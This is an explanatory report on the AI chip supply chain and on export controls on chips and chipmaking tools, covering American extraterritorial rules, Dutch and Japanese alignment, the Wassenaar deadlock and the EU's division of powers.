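# Alliances and Unilateral Action in AI Governance, and the EU's Role in the AI Supply Chain

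## What the AI supply chain is made of, and what it means to act alone or with allies

A government that wants to influence how artificial intelligence (AI) develops abroad, or who may use it, can act alone or with other governments. Unilateral action means that one state adopts an export ban, a law or a subsidy without the agreement of the other states it affects. Allied coordination means that several friendly governments adopt measures in parallel or by agreement, binding or not. The United States has tried both since October 2022, when it began to broadly restrict China's access to advanced chips. The European Union (EU) is in an unusual position. A Dutch company builds machines that are essential to advanced chip factories, and EU law regulates the AI models sold in Europe, but Europeans get most of their AI chips and leading models from elsewhere.

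What a government can achieve by either route depends on who makes what, so the supply chain comes first.

### The path of one AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip for the matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. The consulting firm Accenture estimates that the inputs to a typical chip may cross international borders 70 or more times before the product reaches its final customer. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 study of export control law by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this estimate.

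The AI supply chain starts in mines and refineries. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, and refines almost 90% of them, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano of the American-led supply-chain coalition of that name. The refining share matters more than the mining share because ore from other countries often goes to China for processing. The think tank expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade, even if other countries build refineries now.

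Chip designers lay out circuits with specialised software, mostly from American firms such as Synopsys, though Siemens of Germany also supplies it. Chip design is also largely an American business. Nvidia earned $125.7 billion from chips in 2025, almost 74% more than second-placed Samsung, according to heise's *Chip market grew by over 20 percent in 2025*. Its share of AI accelerators is less certain. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, an automated market summary and therefore a weak source, gives a range of roughly 70% to 86%, depending on what qualifies as an accelerator and whether one counts revenue or units. AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design their own.

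Nvidia has no chip factories, so other companies manufacture its designs. They need lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto a wafer coated in photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines. Nikon and Canon in Japan compete with ASML in older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, but ASML has more than 60% of that market. Japanese firms supply over 90% of photoresists. Both shares come from Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous analysis, and are best treated as approximate. Other chipmaking equipment has more makers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, which all sell tools that deposit and etch the layers of a chip.

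Chip fabrication is also concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other firms' designs, which the industry calls foundry work. It held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce research data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) lists the nearest competitors as Samsung, with 5.9%, and China's SMIC, with 5.4%. The foundry market includes many older and simpler chips, so SMIC's closeness to Samsung is a poor guide to its position in AI. For the most advanced manufacturing processes, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's share at about 90%.

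The processor die from TSMC then needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Three companies produce nearly all of it for the leading American designers: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their rounded shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 were 50%, 33% and 18%, according to Counterpoint Research data in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). This would matter little for export policy, because both firms are subject to the South Korean government's rules. China's CXMT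 has a significant presence only in the wider DRAM market, where it had 9% of third-quarter revenue, according to Counterpoint data in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026).

Packaging joins the processor die to the memory stacks. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows shorter and denser connections than conventional packaging. Malaysia, Vietnam, China and several other countries package ordinary chips in volume, but that capacity is no substitute for CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor die about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages it about eight weeks before, so a shortage at either stage reaches customers months later.

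The main bottleneck in AI chip production has moved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places it in packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then in memory, where all three makers had effectively sold out by spring 2026. Major customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines to equip them. According to Epoch AI, memory also made up 63% of an AI chip's component cost in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 15% for packaging and 13% for the processor die. But cost is a bad measure of leverage, since the processor die is one of the cheaper components and almost all advanced ones come from a single company, TSMC, in Taiwan, which China claims.

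Finished accelerators go into servers, and the servers into data centres. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what countries without their own AI developers can do, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of their time. The few firms that build frontier models are also in these two countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American; Moonshot and Alibaba, which release models that anyone can download, are Chinese. When a user in Madrid types a question into a closed American model, accelerators in a data centre that the developer owns or rents compute the answer, and the developer can refuse service at any time. A user who runs a downloaded model does not face that risk but still needs accelerators.

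No country holds every stage of the AI supply chain. The United States leads in chip design and AI models but depends on Taiwan for fabrication, on South Korea for most HBM and on the Netherlands for EUV machines. China has minerals, models and a growing chip industry, but no source of EUV machines. Taiwan's factories would stop advancing without foreign equipment. Real Instituto Elcano counts more than 50 points along the chain where one region has over 65% of the world market.

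These points give different amounts of leverage. EUV lithography has one supplier, and advanced fabrication and advanced packaging are close to that. Design software and HBM have a handful of suppliers in two or three countries. There is real competition in etching tools, older lithography, ordinary memory, conventional packaging and, increasingly, AI models. A government's leverage depends on how many states have authority over the suppliers, which can differ from the number of suppliers. Many plants refine rare earths, but one government can stop most of them from exporting.

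### What an export control is, and how far it reaches

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Officials consider the product, the buyer and the intended use before granting or refusing one. CSIS divides American controls into four kinds, according to what triggers them. List-based controls apply to specific products. End-user controls apply to particular customers, such as the Chinese firms on the US Entity List, which suppliers need a licence to serve. End-use controls apply to particular purposes, such as producing advanced chips in China, and can cover goods that appear on no list. Services controls apply to people's work, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese chip factory even if none of the factory's tools are American.

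Allied governments have narrower export-control powers than the United States. They can generally add a product to a control list, but their end-use controls mostly cover only military purposes and weapons of mass destruction, and few can target a specific company as easily as the US Commerce Department does.

Measures also differ in whose consent they need and whom they bind. A purely national measure needs no foreign consent and covers goods leaving the country. For example, China imposed export controls in 2023 on gallium and germanium, two metals important for chipmaking.

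An extraterritorial measure is also one government's decision, but it applies to goods outside that government's borders. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States requires licences for certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or tools. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need a US licence to sell to China.

Countries that coordinate their measures each adopt their own in parallel. In 2023, after a reported deal with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each began to require export licences for additional types of chipmaking equipment under their own laws. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade act to cover 23 types. No treaty binds the three countries to keep their controls, so any of them can loosen its own.

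A treaty-based measure takes away that freedom. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges its members not to transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals to states outside the convention. No such treaty covers chips, and the closest equivalent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 states that has agreed on lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) since 1996. Its members decide by consensus and then control the listed items under their own laws, so it is a political commitment rather than a treaty.

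Wassenaar replaced a much stricter regime, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which operated from 1949 to 1994. Through COCOM, the United States and its allies agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and a member needed the others' consent for an exception to export a listed item. Under Wassenaar's founding document, by contrast, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and Russia is a member that can block any change. New items can usually be added only once a year. CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, and describes an informal workaround, "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded members harmonise controls outside the formal lists.

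### Why a central position gives power

Most writing on these controls now draws on the theory of weaponised interdependence, developed by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, services gain value as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster than firms at the edge, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over them can use them for other purposes. This argument challenges an older liberal view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye,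 that economic ties make states depend on one another and so weaken coercion.

It can do so in two ways. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to cut others off from a hub, or to penalise them for using it. The *panopticon effect* is the ability to gather information from what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a central observer can watch every inmate. To use either, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner to hand over data or refuse service. Where hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states concerned may have to work together.

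The article's two cases show that a state can meet some of the conditions without meeting others. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send payment instructions, is headquartered near Brussels and served about 11,000 institutions by 2016. The United States could get data from SWIFT and have countries expelled from it, but only as long as Europe agreed. The big internet companies, by contrast, are under American jurisdiction, and American law let the government obtain information from them without asking any ally. But the United States had no domestic institutions for ordering other states out of the network, so it could use the internet to gather information but not to cut states off.

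Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet and mentioned supply chains only as a likely further case. The chokepoint effect applies readily to chips because ASML's EUV business is a hub, and the Dutch government has both jurisdiction over it and a licensing law. The panopticon effect is weaker for hardware, since a machine in a foreign factory may not send back data on its use, but it reappears with AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent for espionage against about thirty organisations, and attributed the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic could see this because the attackers ran their operation through its service.

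The theory does not cover commodities with many sellers, and its claim that hubs are hard to displace applies only in the short to medium term. A state that uses a chokepoint gives everyone downstream a reason to develop alternatives.

### Who decides in the EU

In the EU, the body with jurisdiction over a hub may not be the one with authority over trade. The Union sets trade policy, so France cannot set its own tariffs, and the European Commission negotiates trade agreements for all 27 members. The Union also makes the rules for products in the single market, including the AI Act. The Commission proposes these rules, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt them together. But under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

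The EU and its member states share responsibility for export controls. Regulation 2021/821 sets one list of dual-use goods for the whole Union, but national authorities decide on most licences. Under Article 9, a member state may also control items not on the list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used that article for its 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment. The EU itself has no power to require controls on semiconductor technology, CSIS notes, and neither the Union nor its members have an equivalent of the US Entity List. To target a particular Chinese company, they would have to use sanctions, which normally need the agreement of all 27 governments.

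An American official who wants to stop the sale of a Dutch machine therefore contacts the Dutch government before the EU. Real Instituto Elcano argues that this is a weakness because 27 separate industrial policies leave Europe less able to negotiate with the United States. But the Netherlands could also act in 2023 without first persuading 26 other governments. The drawback is that one mid-sized country faces pressure from both the United States and China over a machine on which much of the world's chip industry relies.

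### Three questions that decide between acting alone and acting together

Whether a government can act alone depends partly on whether others can replace what it withholds. A state with authority over the only supplier of a product needs no partners. If there are foreign competitors, they can make the sales that the government forbids, which is known as backfill. An American official acknowledged this problem to Reuters after the October 2022 rules, saying that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The availability of substitutes also varies by product within one industry. A Chinese factory that loses access to an American etching tool can look to Japan for a replacement, but one that loses access to EUV machines has no other supplier.

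Extraterritorial rules let one government set a policy whose costs fall on another country's firms. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls effectively closed that market. American chip designers soon bought almost everything the memory makers could produce, so losing China mattered less than it might have. Allies cannot count on other buyers to replace lost sales, and they can also face retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that Dutch alignment with American controls would "not be without consequences".

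The choice between acting alone and acting with allies depends partly on how fast the measure must work. Real Instituto Elcano puts the American lead over China in advanced chips at six to 18 months, so a Wassenaar listing that takes three years would arrive after the technology was no longer at the frontier. One government acting alone can move in days, as the United States did in June 2026 when an order to Anthropic led the company to withdraw two models worldwide. Coordination among a few governments takes longer than acting alone but can be faster than a Wassenaar listing. The Dutch rule on chipmaking equipment, for example, came out eight months after the American controls of October 2022.

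## How the United States controls chips and chipmaking tools beyond its borders

American export controls can apply to a chip or machine that never enters the United States, because American law can still treat it as American.

### What counts as American

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to CSIS, the Act mainly codified existing controls, which had relied on the president's emergency economic powers, but Congress also added a focus on emerging technologies. The Act requires the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control items within American jurisdiction that could support threatening military programmes, help spread weapons or undermine US foreign policy, including its promotion of human rights. BIS uses all of these grounds for its chip rules, arguing that advanced chips help China design weapons, run military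 AI and carry out mass surveillance.

The Export Administration Regulations can apply to an item without requiring a licence to ship it. An American office chair in Lyon is subject to them, for example, but its owner can send it almost anywhere without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything located in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign goods with more controlled American content than the de minimis rule allows and, under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, certain foreign goods made with American technology or tools.

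Under the de minimis rule, an exporter divides the total value of the American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination by the value of the finished product. For most countries, including China, the product stays outside American jurisdiction if the result is 25% or less. For a few countries under the heaviest restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. BIS has set the limit at zero for some products, so a single American part brings them under American jurisdiction.

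The Foreign Direct Product Rule depends on how a product was made, so it can apply to goods with no American parts. BIS has written many versions, including separate ones for Russia, advanced chips, chipmaking tools and particular companies on the Entity List. Each has a two-part test. First, the product must come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a factory whose major equipment does. Second, the exporter must know, or have reason to know, that the product is going to a specified country or customer. If a Taiwanese foundry etches its wafers with a tool based on American technology, its chips can meet the first part of the test, and whether they need a licence then depends on the buyer.

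### How a chip comes under control

BIS classifies AI chips mainly by *total processing performance*, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more is in the most tightly controlled category. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is also in that category if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips together to replace a large one.

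Foundries and packaging companies have to check these classifications too. A due-diligence rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) has required them since January 2025 to presume that an advanced processor they export is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption in several ways, for example if BIS has approved the chip's designer.

If exporting to a destination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the outcome depends heavily on the published review policy. Officials refuse all but exceptional cases under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review has them weigh the buyer and use. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is-informed letter". Nvidia received one in April 2025 for the H20, a slower chip it had designed for China to fall just below the thresholds.

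### A Dutch machine for a Chinese factory

Suppose a Dutch company builds an immersion lithography machine, a deep-ultraviolet model that prints finer patterns by shining light through a film of water. A Chinese factory that makes advanced processors orders one. Controlled American parts make up, say, 12% of the machine's value, and its electronics contain both American and Taiwanese chips.

The ordinary de minimis rule would exempt the sale from American control, because 12% is below the 25% limit for China. But in December 2024 BIS set the limit at zero for the most important chipmaking tools, including advanced lithography machines, if they contain even one listed American chip, such as one in the control unit, and are going to China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

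Even if the Dutch company replaced its American chips with Taiwanese ones, the Foreign Direct Product Rule for chipmaking tools, which dates from the same month, would still cover the machine. The rule applies to a listed tool that contains any chip from a factory whose major equipment derives from American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that such equipment is common enough for it to presume that every chip was made with some. CSIS concludes that effectively all chips now count as American. An exporter that finds a single chip in its machine must therefore determine whether the rule applies before shipping. In principle it can rebut the presumption, but it would have to trace each chip to a factory with no American-derived equipment.

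The Dutch company still needs no American licence, because the rule exempts exporters located in 33 countries unless they have a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The list, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, includes the Netherlands, Japan and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. The exemption also removes the zero limit on American content. The Dutch government then decides whether to allow the export under its own licensing law.

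This exemption depends on where the exporter is. It would not apply if the Dutch company's subsidiary in South Korea shipped the same machine, because South Korea is not on the list. Spare parts sent from the United States to the Chinese factory would also need an American licence, whatever the Dutch government had decided about the machine.

If BIS removed the Netherlands from the list, selling the same machine could require both an American and a Dutch licence, and either government could block the sale. American officials generally apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for tools going to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch company could then rely only on a second exemption, which covers exporters in any country with equivalent controls of its own. Removal from the list would therefore matter most for tools that the Netherlands controls less strictly than the United States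 does. BIS would have to withdraw both exemptions to gain a veto over every Dutch sale.

The United States could act quickly. The December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, before the public comment period closed at the end of January.

An earlier clause works in a similar way for less precise immersion machines. If such a machine will make advanced processors, any American content, however little, brings it under American control, unless the country of export has put the machine on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis U.S. content* records in a footnote that Japan did this in July 2023. Allied governments can therefore keep the decision for themselves by adopting their own controls.

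### The measures of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The October 2022 rules created new export-control categories for high-performance chips, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking tools. They also required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. "Advanced" meant processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. BIS added Foreign Direct Product Rules for advanced chips and supercomputers but not for chipmaking tools, so Chinese factories could keep buying many tools from Japanese and European companies.

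The chip controls also had a gap. They originally covered only chips with both high speed and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. According to CSIS, BIS later judged that these versions offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, to train R1, a reasoning model whose release in January 2025 helped push the Nasdaq down 3.1% in a day.

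The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in October 2023 with two rules. The first, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, dropped the connection-speed test for chips and added one based on performance per square millimetre. It also extended licence requirements to many more countries, and to buyers anywhere that are headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The second, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, applied controls to more types of chipmaking tool.

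By late 2024 BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology, so it issued a new rule for tools. BIS also controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time and, in a companion rule, added Chinese firms to the Entity List. CSIS counts 140 additions across the two rules. Some of these firms were marked Footnote 5, which brings a wider range of foreign tools under American jurisdiction when those firms are the buyers. Officials also redefined advanced memory, because manufacturers could raise memory density by stacking layers or making cells more compact while staying above the 18-nanometre threshold. The new test uses memory cell area and bits per square millimetre.

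BIS said it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the legal authority to control the tools themselves. This does not fully explain the list, since South Korea is also a Wassenaar member but was not exempted. Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, and requiring American licenses for the same machines would have put that cooperation at risk. The exemption let both governments keep control over their own companies' exports, but BIS kept a rule that it could apply to them later.

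### The AI Diffusion Framework

Six weeks later, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control where in the world large AI data centres could be built. As Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the most advanced AI chips. Exceptions to the requirement divided countries into three tiers.

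The first tier consisted of 18 allies that could import chips with few limits: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, made up the third tier and faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the second tier, and each had a cap of 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s or H200s, which have the same score.

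The cap had exceptions. Small orders, up to about 1,700 accelerators a year per buyer, did not count towards it. Companies headquartered in a first-tier country could apply for a status that let them build data centres in the second tier, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country.

Ten EU members were in the first tier and 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the second. Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but if a German company without the special status had sent accelerators to its own data centre in Poland, they would have counted against Poland's cap. The European Commission objected publicly on the day the framework came out.

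Supporters of the framework argued that controls on China alone would shift the problem to other countries, because chips and data centres can move wherever rules are looser. Critics replied that dozens of friendly countries would look for other suppliers. The Trump administration agreed with the critics and added that the rules would burden American companies. It announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before exporters had to comply.

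The framework's text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. As late as August 2026, the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips still applied on paper to goods going anywhere in the world. It was unclear which older requirements had survived. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS did not settle one ambiguity until May 2026, when it confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, as they had since November 2023. The framework was formally repealed in November 2026.

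### What Chinese buyers can get in late 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The following January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The rule covers chips already on sale in the United States with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a total processing performance of about 15,800, but Nvidia's newer B200 is over the limit at about 36,000.

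This was a large change, because the H200's performance score is more than three times the level at which the strictest controls begin and more than six times the H20's. But the change applies only to buyers inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want the same chips elsewhere, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Singapore.

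The administration has since tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips outside China, but not those on direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent significant amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips for China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

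The United States has loosened its controls on chip sales to China, licensing American companies to sell advanced chips there, while it wants the Netherlands and Japan to withhold the machines China needs to make such chips. These policies are in tension but can be reconciled, because a chip is out of date within a few years while a lithography machine can make chips for decades. Selling the chips may therefore reduce China's incentive to build its own industry without giving it the means. But Dutch and Japanese companies bear the cost of this approach, while American companies collect the revenue. Little is on the public record about what the Dutch and Japanese governments think of it.

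### Where the controls fail

A licence requirement for China achieves little if buyers in countries without such a requirement pass the chips on to China. The November rule therefore added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences. It also describes American scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company with about $12 billion in Nvidia chip deals, some of whose chips may have gone to China. BIS threatens import restrictions or a lower status in its licensing system for countries that tolerate evasion.

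Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a European competitor there needs one, even if its home country was among the 18 favoured allies of 2025.

Enforcement also covers chipmaking tools. Payne and Sivakumar's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* describes a recent settlement with the American toolmaker Applied Materials as part of a more aggressive phase of enforcement, in which BIS examines servicing, software support and foreign assembly as well as the original sale.

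Rented computing power was harder to control, because export rules apply when an item moves or changes hands. A chip in Malaysia does neither when an engineer in Shanghai logs in to use it. The November rule instead attaches a condition to the chip's shipment, so the seller and the data centre have to investigate who the customers are and who owns them. This also applies in Europe, where a data centre in Frankfurt that rents significant computing power to a company headquartered in China may need an American licence for its next delivery of chips. It is less clear how far the rule covers chips already installed abroad.

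Companies can also design products to avoid the controls. Nvidia legally made slower chips for China that stayed within a published threshold, and any numerical threshold encourages the same response. Toolmakers have a similar incentive to remove American parts, because a machine with less American content could once escape the de minimis rule. The December 2024 presumption removes most of that benefit for exporters outside the 33 exempt countries. It also gives China a stronger reason to build chip factories without any American-derived equipment, because only chips from those factories would be free of the rule. BIS cites Chinese funding for domestic toolmakers as a response to its earlier controls.

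The United States has also reversed its policy often. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) then suspended the extension for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China put off new controls on rare earths. The administration also agreed in July 2025 to license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, three months after restricting them.

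It has even become harder to predict who will write the rules. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This makes it harder for allied governments to know which American officials can promise that a control or an exemption will last.

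## How Dutch, Japanese and EU export controls are aligned with American ones

The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, after confidential talks with the Biden administration ended in late January of that year.

### The understanding of January 2023

The Biden administration consulted its allies before issuing the October 2022 rules but did not wait for them to act. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could, so a long negotiation would have let them stock up. American officials also wanted to show they would not ask allies to accept losses the United States would not accept itself.

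The United States could disrupt Chinese chipmaking on its own, at least for a while. The October rules covered 11 types of advanced equipment with no foreign substitute, and nearly every Chinese chip factory depended on American tools. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace those tools alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had avoided these product lines because a rival tool could cost billions of dollars to develop and win only a small share of a market that American companies dominated. The export ban removed American companies from the Chinese market, which might have made the investment worthwhile. A Japanese toolmaker that established itself in China could then have challenged its American competitors elsewhere.

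American officials therefore mainly asked the Netherlands and Japan to prevent backfill and to withhold advanced lithography machines, which American companies do not make. Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99% of the world market for the main types in 2019. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the outcome included both measures.

The Dutch government stopped licensing exports of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China in 2019, but had not settled which older, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines to restrict. CSIS expected the restrictions to start at immersion machines, the most precise DUV type, because an American national commission had concluded in 2021 that China needed them to make chips at 16 nanometres or below. The Dutch rule issued in 2023 did cover immersion machines, though at first only the more precise models.

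The three governments published no agreement. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since they still had details to settle. The governments also kept quiet because China has often punished other governments with trade restrictions, and a signing ceremony would have invited more.

The same concern helps explain why neither ally's rule named China, but their laws also favoured rules that don't name a country. Both countries' control systems grew out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding document rules out targeting any state, and both work mainly by listing goods. Officials consider the destination only when they decide on a licence, so a rule that looks neutral can stop sales to China while sales to Taiwan continue. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government might never publish some of the most important changes, such as a move from case-by-case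 review to a presumption of denial.

### What Dutch and Japanese law allows

Most entries on the EU's common dual-use list come from Wassenaar and three similar forums for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. In June 2023 the Dutch trade minister used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers items not on that list, to issue the Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors. It took effect that September and covered lithography machines and some tools that deposit thin layers of material on a wafer.

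In September 2024, the Dutch government extended the rule to two older immersion models, ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States had required licences for some sales of these machines since late 2023. After the change, ASML applied to the Dutch government for licences instead.

A Dutch rule does not automatically bind exporters elsewhere in the EU. Suppose a dealer in Belgium buys a used Dutch machine and wants to resell it to a Chinese factory. The European Commission publishes the national control lists, and Article 10 of the EU regulation lets Belgian officials require a licence for an item on the Dutch list, even if Belgium has no list of its own. They must first inform the dealer that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. One country's controls can therefore apply elsewhere in the EU, but only if officials there notice a sale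 and choose to intervene.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 requires exporters to get the trade ministry's permission for goods that the government designates as important to international peace and security. A cabinet order sets out the broad categories, and a ministerial ordinance adds the technical specifications. The ministry added 23 types of chipmaking equipment by amending the ordinance, effective July 2023. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. Exporters can use simplified licences for about 40 friendly destinations but need individual licences for the rest, including China.

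The Dutch and Japanese lists reflect the two American requests. The Dutch rule mainly covers lithography, where the Netherlands controls the chokepoint. Japan's rule covers many deposition, etching and cleaning tools, which Japanese companies could have sold in place of American ones.

### Whether allies can act outside Wassenaar

The Dutch and Japanese governments can control items that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not list, and both did so in 2023. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a critique of a bill now before the US Congress, states that they cannot, but CSIS's earlier study of allied law described the equipment covered by the Dutch rule as "previously uncontrolled". That study also found that allies can generally add goods to their lists without a multilateral decision, so a lack of legal authority alone cannot explain why they control less than the United States.

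*New Momentum, Old Problems* also argues that controls on DUV lithography would need "intensive legislative input" in both countries. But in 2023 ministers used existing laws, and both rules took effect within about seven months of the January understanding.

The claim is closer to the truth for controls on particular customers. Japan's list of restricted foreign customers covers only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. No ally had publicly placed Chinese AI or chip companies under such controls when CSIS's study of allied law appeared in early 2025. A Dutch minister can therefore require a licence for a type of machine fairly quickly, but would struggle to block everything Dutch companies sell to one Chinese chipmaker.

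### The deadlock at Wassenaar and the EU's way around it

Russia can veto any new entry on the Wassenaar control lists. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most of the other members have imposed sanctions that deny it the kinds of goods on those lists, so it has little reason to help them control more. CSIS considers consensus on anything with geopolitical implications "unfeasible" while Russia takes part. The existing lists still apply, but they have fallen behind in fast-moving fields such as chips and quantum computing.

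This was a particular problem for the EU, because the Commission can update the common list only in line with commitments that member states have made in such forums. When the forums stalled, much of the common list stopped being updated. Several member states, including Spain, France, Italy and Germany, followed the Dutch example and adopted national controls under Article 9. Exporters then faced different rules depending on which EU country they shipped from.

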